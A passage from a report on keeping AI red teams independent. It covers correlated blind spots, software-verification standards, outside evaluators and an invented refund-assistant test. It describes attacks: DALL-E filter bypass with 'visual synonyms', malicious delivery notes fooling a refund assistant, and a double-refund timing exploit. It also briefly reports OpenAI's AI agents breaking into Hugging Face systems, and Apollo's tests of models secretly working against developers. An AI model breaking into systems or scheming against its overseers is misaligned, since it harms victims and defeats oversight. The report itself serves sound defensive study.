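| Paired, thinks much as the developers do | 0.3 | 0.5 | 70 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Paired, still thinks differently | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70 | 16.8 | 13.2 |

For the paired tester, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21c. This equals the isolated tester's 0.18 when c is about 0.43. Above that, pairing leaves more flaws unfound than isolation.

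A manager who counts findings would prefer the paired tester in either case, because she reports 70 flaws and the isolated tester reports 40. But when c is 0.5, the developers would have found 59.5 of those 70 without her. If drift in thinking raises c from 0.2 to 0.5 over two years, she still reports 70 of every 100 flaws, but the number that nobody finds rises by almost half.

A tester can learn how a system works in a few weeks, but probably takes longer to absorb its developers' ways of thinking. If so, r falls quickly and c rises slowly, and a pairing that helps in its first months could later do harm. No one has measured how quickly either change happens in an AI team.

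The break-even value of c depends heavily on how much she learns. If pairing only cuts r from 0.6 to 0.5, it stops helping once c passes 0.13. If it cuts r to 0.4, the limit is 0.27. So a briefing that teaches a tester little is worth having only if it barely changes how she thinks.

The example favors the isolated tester because it sets her correlation with the developers at zero. An experiment from the 1980s gives reason to doubt that separation achieves this.

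### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to do the same job. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped this would make software very reliable, since two versions that fail independently should rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

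Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same requirements for a missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version. They could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

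Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. Based on the published statistics, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the shared errors weren't confined to classmates. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer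 in the group shared several faults with others.

Nobody had told these students how anyone else was thinking about the problem. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. A red team and a development team that never meet may likewise miss the same flaw because it is hard to see.

The experiment studied programmers rather than testers. But in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about 1990, the two researchers argue that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who construct test data are likely to make them too. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

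### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" in a classroom, and that proper development methods would have removed most of the faults. They also said that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

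Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the result of a vote among programs depends on their failures. They also denied that the students' work was poor. The students' programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson accepted that the UCLA test cases might have been harder. The students also had more room to write different programs, because they had only been told what the program must do, while the UCLA programmers had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms.

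Knight and Leveson also write in their reply that a NASA-led group repeated the experiment and reached the same conclusion. The group, which included one of the former students who had criticised the original experiment, analysed 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

The reply quotes the critics selectively, but it is convincing on the main point, because a study that doesn't test independence can't show that programs are independent. Better methods might still reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson accepted this but asked for experiments to prove it. They never claimed that several versions are useless, and they had said from the start that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others.

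A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports both halves of that position. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile problem to AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Programs in this group failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them. But majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

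Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs, which is the same quantity as c. Among the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 had a correlation of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs. This suggests that if a company builds a product with one vendor's agent and attacks it with another's, the two agents may still share blind spots. However, the evidence comes from a single programming problem, and attacking a product is a different task.

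### Why separate people miss the same flaws

Two testers' misses can be correlated even if the testers have no contact. Suppose half of the refund assistant's flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each tester has a 10% chance of missing any easy flaw and a 90% chance of missing any hard one. Each tester then misses 50% of the flaws overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 25%. Instead, both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% of the total, which makes c in the formula 0.64.

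Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, prove that this happens whenever one method is applied twice and some faults are harder for it to find than others. They also show that the correlation between two methods can fall to zero or below if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

They illustrate this with an experiment that resembles a comparison of white-box and black-box testers. Psychologists taught computer science students the principles of railway signalling, then trained half to check a program by reading its code and half to test it by running it. Each student checked two programs, each containing eight planted faults taken from real ones at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained.

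The testers and checkers had trouble with different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to estimate what different pairs of people would miss across both programs.

| Two people working separately | Faults both would miss | If their misses were independent | c |
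|---|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% | 0.26 |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% | 0.29 |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% | −0.07 |

The last column, and the independence figures for two people of the same kind, follow from the published averages. The mixed pair does best even though testers do worse than checkers on average. But the correlation between a checker and a tester varied by program: it was slightly positive for one and negative for the other. The participants were students, each program had only eight faults, and the joint figures come from a model, not from actual pairs.

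Still, if the isolated tester's misses had a correlation of 0.26 with the developers', as two code checkers' did, she would leave about 24% of the shop's flaws unfound instead of 18%. Pairing would then help until c reached about 0.7. This doesn't prove that pairing is better, because the paired tester would presumably start from the same overlap and add to it. But putting a red team in another building isn't enough to make it think differently. A tester who attacks the product in a way its developers never would, for instance by spending a week as a dishonest customer, may lower the correlation more than one who repeats the developers' tests in isolation.

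### What to measure in AI teams

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have described their red teams in some detail, but their accounts don't compare what internal and external testers found on the same model. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret if the two groups had different access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. Insiders might find more flaws because of their knowledge, while outsiders might find stranger ones because of their distance from the developers. To separate the effects of knowledge and distance, researchers could give the design documents to some insiders and some outsiders and withhold them from the rest.

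The most informative number would be the percentage of the developers' missed flaws that each tester finds. In the shop's example it is 40% for the isolated tester, and either 35% or 56% for the paired one. Researchers can't calculate it from an ordinary record of findings, because the record omits flaws that everyone missed. They would have to plant flaws, as the psychologists did with the signalling programs, or wait for customers and criminals to discover real ones.

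Whoever plants flaws in an AI system can only use flaws that somebody has already thought of, so they should draw on real incidents and belong to neither team. They also need a rule for what counts as finding a flaw, since an attack may work once in a hundred attempts. They should record how much harm each flaw could do, because Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method can be good at finding small faults and still do little to improve reliability.

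The study needn't be enormous if the developers search first and the testers then look only for planted flaws the developers missed. About 85 such flaws per group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a paired tester who finds 35% of them from one who finds 56%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. The formula treats each flaw as a separate trial, so a study with only a few testers would need more flaws. Comparing the share of all planted flaws that neither the developers nor the testers find, 19.5% against 13.2%, would take more than 500 flaws per group.

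As a simpler first step, a company can record, for each finding, whether the developers already knew about the flaw and whether the tester used inside knowledge to find it. If the tester attacks first without that knowledge and again after a briefing, the company can compare the results to see what the briefing added, although some of the improvement will come from practice. The company should also record which lines of attack the tester planned before the briefing and dropped afterwards, and have someone else try them.

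## How can a red team work with developers and stay independent?

A tester can spend two weeks learning a system from its developers without letting them decide what she attacks, whom she tells or who pays her. Software engineers have long treated these as separate matters. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2005), covers verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its requirements and does what its users need. Its annex on independent checking covers technical, managerial and financial independence.

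Checkers are technically independent if they didn't build the software and form their own view of what could be wrong with it. They are managerially independent if they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report their results without the developers' approval. They are financially independent if someone outside development controls their budget, so that nobody can end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

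None of this requires the checkers to be ignorant. IEEE wants them to work in parallel with the developers and give early feedback, while the software is still easy to change. The 2004 edition of the standard also added a definition of "integrated" independent checking, presumably for checkers who work closely with developers. (IEEE (2025) has since extended the standard to hardware and whole systems.) A red team at the online shop could divide things up like this:

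| Kind of independence | What the red team can share with developers | What it keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Design documents, source code, known weaknesses | Its attack plans, its tools and its own list of what could go wrong |
| Managerial | A timetable and regular meetings | Its choice of targets, its severity ratings and its boss |
| Financial | An office and test machines | Its budget, and decisions about testers' pay and promotion |

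Official advice on AI may offer only part of this independence. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) requires the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for developing and providing the system. But the same manager helps to set the test's scope and duration, allocates its budget and assigns its staff. In IEEE's terms, the planner has technical independence, some managerial independence and no financial independence. A manager who wants an easy test can pay for three days of attacks when the system needs thirty, without interfering with the planner. The institute does want the whole exercise to take place under senior management, which may discourage this.

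### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan. American regulators have advised banks since 2011 on how to check those models, and they replaced the 2011 advice in April 2026. The current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get it changed.

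The guidance wouldn't cover the refund assistant even if the shop were a bank. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators that issued the guidance, says it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Effective challenge is therefore only an analogy for AI red teams, but it adds influence to IEEE's list. Four part-time interns could have their own budget and boss but lack the influence to make a senior engineer fix anything.

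The regulators also write that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. They mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators, so they don't think organisation is irrelevant. But by this standard, a company achieves very little if it only moves its red team to another floor.

### Three lines of defence

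*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model from finance to AI companies. The first line is the managers who run research, build products and are responsible for the risks. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help the first line and question its work. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors.

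Schuett suggests that the third line could engage a red team to check whether the first two have missed any risks. Many AI red teams are closer to the second line, since they advise developers as well as challenge them. According to critics whom Schuett cites, second-line staff in banks often get too close to the people who make the profits and adopt their attitude to risk. The critics add that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

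A large company could have both kinds of red team. Most testers would work with developers all year, while a few would work for internal audit and test whatever the auditors thought the others had neglected. But Schuett notes that people in other industries often think internal auditors arrive too late and side with management.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisations followed the three-lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns only the third line, internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that had no audit, though an audit may well make managers feel safer even if it doesn't reduce risk.

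### A reporting line outside the product team

A tester whose pay and promotion depend on the product director has a reason to lower a rating two days before launch. She has less reason to do so if she reports to someone with no stake in the launch date. At the online shop, that person could be the head of finance, who has to explain the losses if a thief succeeds. A company with several red teams can put them under one head, as Google did, so that no product manager controls a tester's career.

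This safeguard is meant to keep testers from becoming less candid over time, but it doesn't help when a tester sincerely shares the developers' assumptions. It also takes time, because the head of finance will need a longer explanation of why a delivery note can fool a language model. Developers may also be more guarded with someone who reports elsewhere.

The best evidence for this reporting line is the US Navy's long-lived submarine red team, though the reporting line doesn't fully explain that team's survival. For AI companies, the support comes from professional advice such as Schuett's, and no published study has tested the safeguard in their red teams.

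### The right to choose targets and escalate findings

P13's list of sensitive words shows why a red team needs to choose some of its own targets. The shop could let its testers spend a third of their attack time on targets they choose without approval from outside the team, within safety and legal limits. The product manager can still suggest targets for the rest of that time.

The team also needs a way to escalate findings that a product manager would rather ignore. OWASP recommends clear, documented procedures for bringing critical problems to senior management, and thinks structured reporting and escalation might be the most important test of a mature AI red team. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team confirm its escalation route during preparation, when nobody yet knows whose work will look bad. P8's team might have used such a route when angry leaders stopped its attacks on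 the weather software, if the route led to someone other than those leaders.

The regular meetings that OWASP advises help to spread findings, but a developer can also use them to press for a lower rating. The red team can guard against this by circulating its written findings and ratings before the meeting. Developers may add comments, and the tester may change her rating, but the original stays in the record with the reason for the change.

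Both rights take up senior people's time. Testers may also spend their free third on attacks that are clever but harmless. A head of finance who gets an urgent message every week will eventually stop reading them. The advice comes from practitioners and officials, and its effect on what AI red teams find or report is unknown.

### A limit on hours spent on fixes

Testers' duties drift a few hours at a time, so the obvious response is a limit in hours. The organisation might cap the time testers spend designing, building and maintaining defences at a fifth of their week. In the invented model of a six-person team that loses an hour a week to every finding, the team would reach this limit in its ninth week. After that, the developers would have to maintain new fixes themselves or pay for software to do it.

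The limit forces managers to decide who will maintain a defence. Without it, the job tends to go to whoever helped last time. But some fixes will be slower and worse, since the tester often understands the attack best. The team also needs an exception for emergencies, such as when thieves are emptying the shop's account. Someone should record how often the team uses the exception, because using it every week would amount to having no limit. The case for the limit rests on arithmetic and common sense, as no AI company has published a trial of one.

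### Retesting by someone who did not advise on the fix

Red teams could adapt the auditors' rule against reviewing one's own work. After developers fix a flaw, a tester who didn't work on the fix would try to break it. She would first get the original finding without any explanation of the fix, so that she starts from the attacker's goal rather than the developers' changes. After a day or two, she would read about the fix and try again.

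Having a second tester check important fixes addresses self-review, and also drift in thinking if she works differently from the first. Two testers with the same training may overlook the same thing, as the students who checked railway signalling programs did. If the first tester attacks by writing persuasive messages, the second might read the code. Each check takes a few days of the second tester's time, plus the time the original tester needs to write a report that a stranger can follow. A team of two quickly runs out of uninvolved people.

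Professional rules in accounting and computer security support the principle. The psychologists' experiment supports a change of method. Neither involved AI red teams.

### Rotation

A tester who has worked with the same developers for two years knows their product well, but she may also have become less candid out of loyalty to them and come to share their assumptions about which attacks are silly. Rotating testers between products addresses both problems.

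Rotating a tester off a product also loses what she knows about it. For at least a few weeks, her replacement will miss flaws that she would have found. If the shop rotates testers too often, nobody will understand the refund assistant well enough to attack it. If it never rotates them, they may start to miss the same flaws as the developers. A team with two testers on a product can replace one at a time, so that one always knows the system while the other still asks why it works that way. Any recommended rotation period, whether one year or three, is a guess without measurements of how fast testers absorb developers' assumptions.

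### Attacks withheld from developers

Developers need examples to repair a flaw, but if they get all of them, the red team cannot tell whether the repair works on anything else. Suppose the testers have 300 malicious delivery notes. They tell the developers about the flaw straight away, hand over 200 notes and keep 100 for the retest. They withhold whole types of note, such as every note that quotes an invented court order, because notes withheld at random would closely resemble the ones the developers trained on.

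Even if none of the 100 withheld notes works, the true success rate for notes of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Each time the developers learn their score and adjust the filter, they also learn a little about the withheld notes. This makes the set a weaker test, so the red team has to keep writing new notes.

Withholding attacks from developers stops them from fitting a defence to the test and gives testers a reason to keep inventing attacks. This safeguard has better evidence than the others because researchers have measured the problem in AI models. The Gemini 2.5 experiments show that testing on familiar attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, but they don't show that red teams with secret test sets stay independent for longer.

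The main drawback is a weaker repair, since the developers train on 200 notes instead of 300. The red team should never hide a serious flaw, because customers could lose money or get hurt while the testers kept their test material secret.

### Fresh testers

A fresh tester, unlike someone rotated in from the red team, has never worked with the team or the developers. She attacks the system for a week or two without a briefing from either. At the shop, she might come from the returns desk, where she has spent ten years listening to dishonest customers, so she may know tricks that neither team has seen.

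This helps counter drift in thinking, though her different experience probably matters more than her distance from the two teams. The team will already know most of what she finds, and a regular tester will have to teach her the rules and sort through her results. The young engineers in the missile defence programme are an encouraging precedent, but nobody compared them with veterans given the same time and money. Outside evaluators paid by the company are another source of fresh testers, but they have problems too.

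### Eight weeks with the refund assistant

Suppose the shop wants to raise the limit on automatic refunds from £50 to £200, and gives its red team eight weeks to test the change. One tester works on it for the first seven weeks, while a colleague has no involvement until the eighth. The shop keeps one version of the assistant running for the test accounts, so that the monthly retraining doesn't change the target partway through. Before anyone attacks, the developers list every weakness they know about and give the list to the head of finance in a sealed envelope.

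In the first two weeks, the tester has only what a customer has. She orders a kettle, asks to return it and posts an empty box. The assistant refunds her as soon as the courier scans the label, before anyone at the warehouse opens the parcel. The developers' list doesn't include this attack, because they think of parcels as the warehouse's responsibility. The shop learns from these weeks what a thief could do without inside help, and can compare the later weeks with them. The tester also writes down the attacks she would try next if nobody told her anything more.

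She spends weeks three and four with the developer who connected the assistant to the payment system. He tells her that the payment system is sometimes slow, and that if it doesn't respond within ten seconds, the assistant sends the refund request again. Occasionally both requests go through. The sealed list includes this problem as a nuisance for the accountants. An outsider would have found it only by luck. She also learns that the developer assumes no customer can tell when the payment system is slow, which is why he assures her that the problem hardly matters.

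In weeks five and six she stops meeting the developers and doesn't tell them her plans. She times ordinary refunds and finds that the system slows down every night from half past eleven until one, when it backs up its records. She then claims one refund of £180 on each of twenty accounts during the backup, and the shop pays seven of them twice. The alert doesn't go off because it counts the refunds the assistant approves, which is one per account. She also spends two days on the attacks she wrote down in week two and later dropped, in case the developer had talked her out of a good one. This phase tests whether inside knowledge leads to a working attack, and whether the defenders notice it when nobody has warned them.

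In week seven, the tester and the developers work on repairs together. The developers give each refund a reference number, so that the payment system can reject a second request with the same number. The tester suggests building it from the order number and the date, so that a customer who is owed a further partial refund the next day can still get it. To catch empty boxes, the assistant could wait to issue a refund until the warehouse has weighed the parcel, but honest customers would then wait two more days for their money. Customer service accepts the delay only for refunds above £50.

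The colleague arrives in week eight with the original findings and no explanation of the repairs. For two days she finds nothing. Then she reads how the shop builds the reference number and sees that it includes the date. She asks for a refund just before midnight, during the backup. The assistant sends the first request five seconds before midnight and the second five seconds after. Because the dates differ, so do the reference numbers, and the shop pays twice. The first tester could have found this too, but she had put the date there for a sensible reason and would have had to doubt her own idea. The last week shows whether a repair holds up when someone with no stake in it tests it. If the colleague reports the flaw and leaves the new repair to the developers, she can test that one too.

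The schedule won't prove that pairing makes red teams better, because the tester has had more practice by week five than in week one and can't unlearn what the developer told her. It also takes eight weeks of testers' time, which is a lot for a feature that saves customers a phone call. A company with less at stake could shorten every phase, but it should keep the order, because a tester can't do a blind test after being briefed.

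### Warning signs, and how they mislead

OWASP suggests tracking how many vulnerabilities a red team discovers, how long detection takes, how much of the system the tests cover, how many findings are false alarms and how well the fixes work. A drifting team could do well on all of these. Four other measures address drift more directly, but they are proposals based on reasoning, and nobody has checked whether they predict drift in AI teams.

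| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours spent attacking | It falls for months | Replaying last year's attacks counts as attacking | Testers log filter repairs as attacks |
| Share of findings new to the developers | It falls between similar tests | It also falls when developers get better at finding flaws | Developers put "prompt injection" on the sealed list and claim to have known everything |
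| Share of findings downgraded before release | Downgrades cluster just before launches | Some downgrades are correct | Testers give a low rating from the start |
| Repairs that pass the first tester's check but fail a colleague's | They become more common | A handful of repairs is too few to show a trend | Managers give the colleague half a day |

The first measure depends heavily on how the shop defines attacking. Over the eight weeks, the two testers worked a combined 320 hours and spent 200 of them, or 62.5%, attacking. If the shop counts pairing as part of the attack, the figure is 87.5% for the same work. Either definition is defensible, so the shop should pick one and keep it. It should also look at a whole quarter, since a week of planned repair would otherwise look like an emergency.

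The share of a tester's findings that are new to the developers can fall even when the number of new findings rises. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, 30% of the isolated tester's findings were new. The paired tester who still thought differently found more new flaws, but they made up only 24% of her findings. When she came to think like the developers, the share fell to 15%. A manager who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that pairing had been a mistake from the start. He should also look at the number of new findings, and compare paired tests with other paired tests.

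Downgrades are the hardest to interpret because some are justified, as when a developer points out that a flaw affects only a discontinued product. The shop could have someone who doesn't know the launch date rate a sample of findings from the evidence alone. If those ratings are regularly higher than the final ones, somebody is softening the findings, even if the record shows no downgrades because the tester lowered the ratings before writing anything down. This check would miss flaws that the tester mentioned over lunch and left out of the report. To catch those, the head of finance would have to compare the report with the tester's attack log.

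OWASP recommends that an interdisciplinary advisory group review a red team's metrics and thresholds. For these four measures, the group should include people from outside both the red team and the development team, since either team can improve its own numbers by changing what it records. Nobody's bonus should depend on the measures either, because a tester with a target for new findings could report the same flaw separately in every language where it appears.

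## Can outside evaluators supply the independence that an internal team lacks?

A tester from outside the company doesn't work beside the developers or depend on the product director for a promotion, and she may know things that nobody in the company knows. But she can depend on the company in other ways. The two people who told Ren and colleagues about pressure to be lenient were both contractors. When an AI company lets an outsider test an unreleased model, it decides what she can see, and it often pays her and has a say in what she publishes.

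### What outsiders add

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: outsiders discover new risks, attack existing safeguards, supply expertise the company lacks and provide an independent assessment, which reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

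The white paper has good examples of the first three. Testers of DALL-E got past its filter for sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like what the filter forbids, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Scientists examined how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. This is OpenAI's account of its own testing, and it doesn't show how many of these problems its employees would have found without outside testers.

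OpenAI can also keep using the outsiders' work after they leave. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the testers had written. It then checked automatically whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or safely reworded each one. OpenAI can repeat this test with every release for much less than the original exercise cost. But the test is now internal and made of familiar attacks, and a good score is weaker evidence of safety each time OpenAI reuses the test.

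### What the company still decides

OpenAI's teams usually make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know the early results and what the new model is likely to be good at. They chose natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3. They then recruit outside testers with expertise in those areas. These testers can broaden the search, and in exploratory tests they may try whatever they like, but the choice of testers still partly determines what they will find. For example, if the online shop hires only a fraud expert, she probably won't ask the refund assistant how to remove a stain.

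OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers get. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but OpenAI may change it so much before release that the results no longer apply. A nearly finished version tests the safeguards, though it may lack the monitoring that OpenAI adds for real customers. The released product includes both, but customers are already using it. Ahmad and colleagues write that deeper access might be useful for other kinds of assessment, such as studying a model's internals. For red teaming, they list only access that lets testers query a model or product, so testers would miss some flaws that only white-box access reveals.

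After testing, OpenAI decides whether each example breaks one of its policies. If no policy applies, it decides whether to write one or change the model's behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what is safe. An outside tester can argue that an answer is dangerous but can't make OpenAI agree.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the white paper. Findings go out of date as models change. The work costs a lot, can harm testers who read disturbing material, and may reveal attacks that criminals can copy. Testers who see a model early might gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge the answers. Ahmad and colleagues also concede that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it reveals. This means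 that somebody outside the company should decide how bad a finding must be before the company has to act, a decision the company currently makes itself.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contracts treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Assessors must also get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. This payment rule removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor may still worry about getting another contract.

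These terms apply even to well-known evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) begins with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A legal team might well look only for trade secrets, but a communications team normally cares about the company's reputation too. OpenAI also decides what goes into its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outsiders' findings there "where possible and relevant".

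If a developer can decide which outside reports are published, its choices can mislead readers even if every tester is honest. Suppose the refund assistant has a serious flaw and the shop hires five outside testers, each with a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is only about 0.2% (0.3^5), but the chance that at least one does is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). So if the shop can choose which reports come out, it can usually publish an all-clear from an outsider nobody pressured. To interpret that report, readers would need to know how many testers the shop hired and what the others found. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it selects reports this way, but readers who see only approved reports can't check.

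An outside evaluator can refuse to give an assessment, which an employee usually can't do. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, and its list of tests, *Scheming research*, includes an entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The entry's only key finding is "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." Readers learn little about the model from this refusal, but they do know that Apollo hasn't vouched for it.

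### Testing without an invitation

Some outsiders test released products without asking permission. They choose their own targets and need no approval to publish, which makes them the most independent testers, but the developer can still close their accounts.

In 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, that asked companies for protection. According to 01net's Italian report on the letter, *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*, the terms of service of most popular models often forbid research into the models' weaknesses. Companies adopted these terms to deter abuse, but they can use them to suspend or sue a researcher acting in good faith. Many researchers need their accounts for other work, so the risk of suspension may be enough to discourage them.

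The signatories wanted a "safe harbor" (a promise not to punish responsible testing) and direct channels for reporting flaws. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* quotes Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, who said that outsiders now have an effect only through "gotcha" moments that publicly embarrass a company.

Suppose a student finds she can trick the refund assistant with a delivery note. The shop's terms forbid false statements in orders, so if she reports the flaw, she admits to breaking them. She can keep quiet, or she can post the trick anonymously, in which case thieves learn about it at the same time as the shop. With a safe harbour, she could tell the shop first and publish after it had time to fix the flaw. The shop would need rules to distinguish her from a thief who claims to be a researcher when caught,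 such as requiring testers to use their own accounts and return any money.

A safe harbour protects people who can attack a product from the outside, but it doesn't give them access to training data, unreleased models or what employees know.

### Evaluators inside the building

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigate its internal records. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

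Six days gave the investigators very little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Even so, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the report with revealing the scale of the attack. Someone who could only query OpenAI's public models could not have reconstructed it.

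In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement in which AI companies would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September.

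*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The danger from an advanced model depends partly on how its developer uses it internally, which a tester outside the company can't observe. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months, that also covers how the company monitors its own AI agents and what it permits them to do. These arguments rest on reasoning about the work rather than evidence from practice, because companies had barely begun to host such evaluators.

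Continuous assessment also puts evaluators among the developers for months, so they may drift toward the developers' views. An evaluator who visits for six days runs little risk of this but may not notice that some transcripts are missing.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business within the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, or how far a model does what people intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

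Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In the long term, Anthropic wants governments or pooled funds to pay evaluators. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. Accenture may evaluate other AI companies as well.

Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic counts this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how models are used in ordinary offices. But a consulting firm that sells AI projects has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it uses, and to avoid frightening its own customers. Auditors face a similar conflict when they sell other services to the company whose accounts they check. Accenture's size could make it more independent, since losing one client would hurt it less than it would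 hurt a small evaluator. There is no report to judge yet, so both effects are only reasonable guesses.

Evaluators published their own conditions that month in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

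On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside them). According to OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessor needs.

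| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
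| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks and may not publish results about internal-only models |
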